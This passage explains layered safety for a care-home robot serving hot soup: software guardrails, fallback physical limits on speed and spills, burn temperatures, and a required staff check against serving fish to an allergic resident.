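Only the guardrails can keep the robot a metre away from a running child, check that the table is clear, and have the robot put the bowl down instead of handing it to someone half asleep.

If the guardrails miss a visiting toddler who runs into the tray, the robot is moving only at a slow walking pace and the lid keeps in most of the soup. A child's skin burns in about three seconds at 55 °C, so even a small spill could cause an injury. A home with many young visitors might serve the soup at 50 °C, at which a burn takes about 45 seconds. If the certified speed limit has also failed, the gears still hold the base to 1 metre per second.

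None of the physical measures would stop the robot from taking fish soup to a resident who is allergic to fish. The software has to check for this, and because the mistake could be fatal, a member of staff has to check too.
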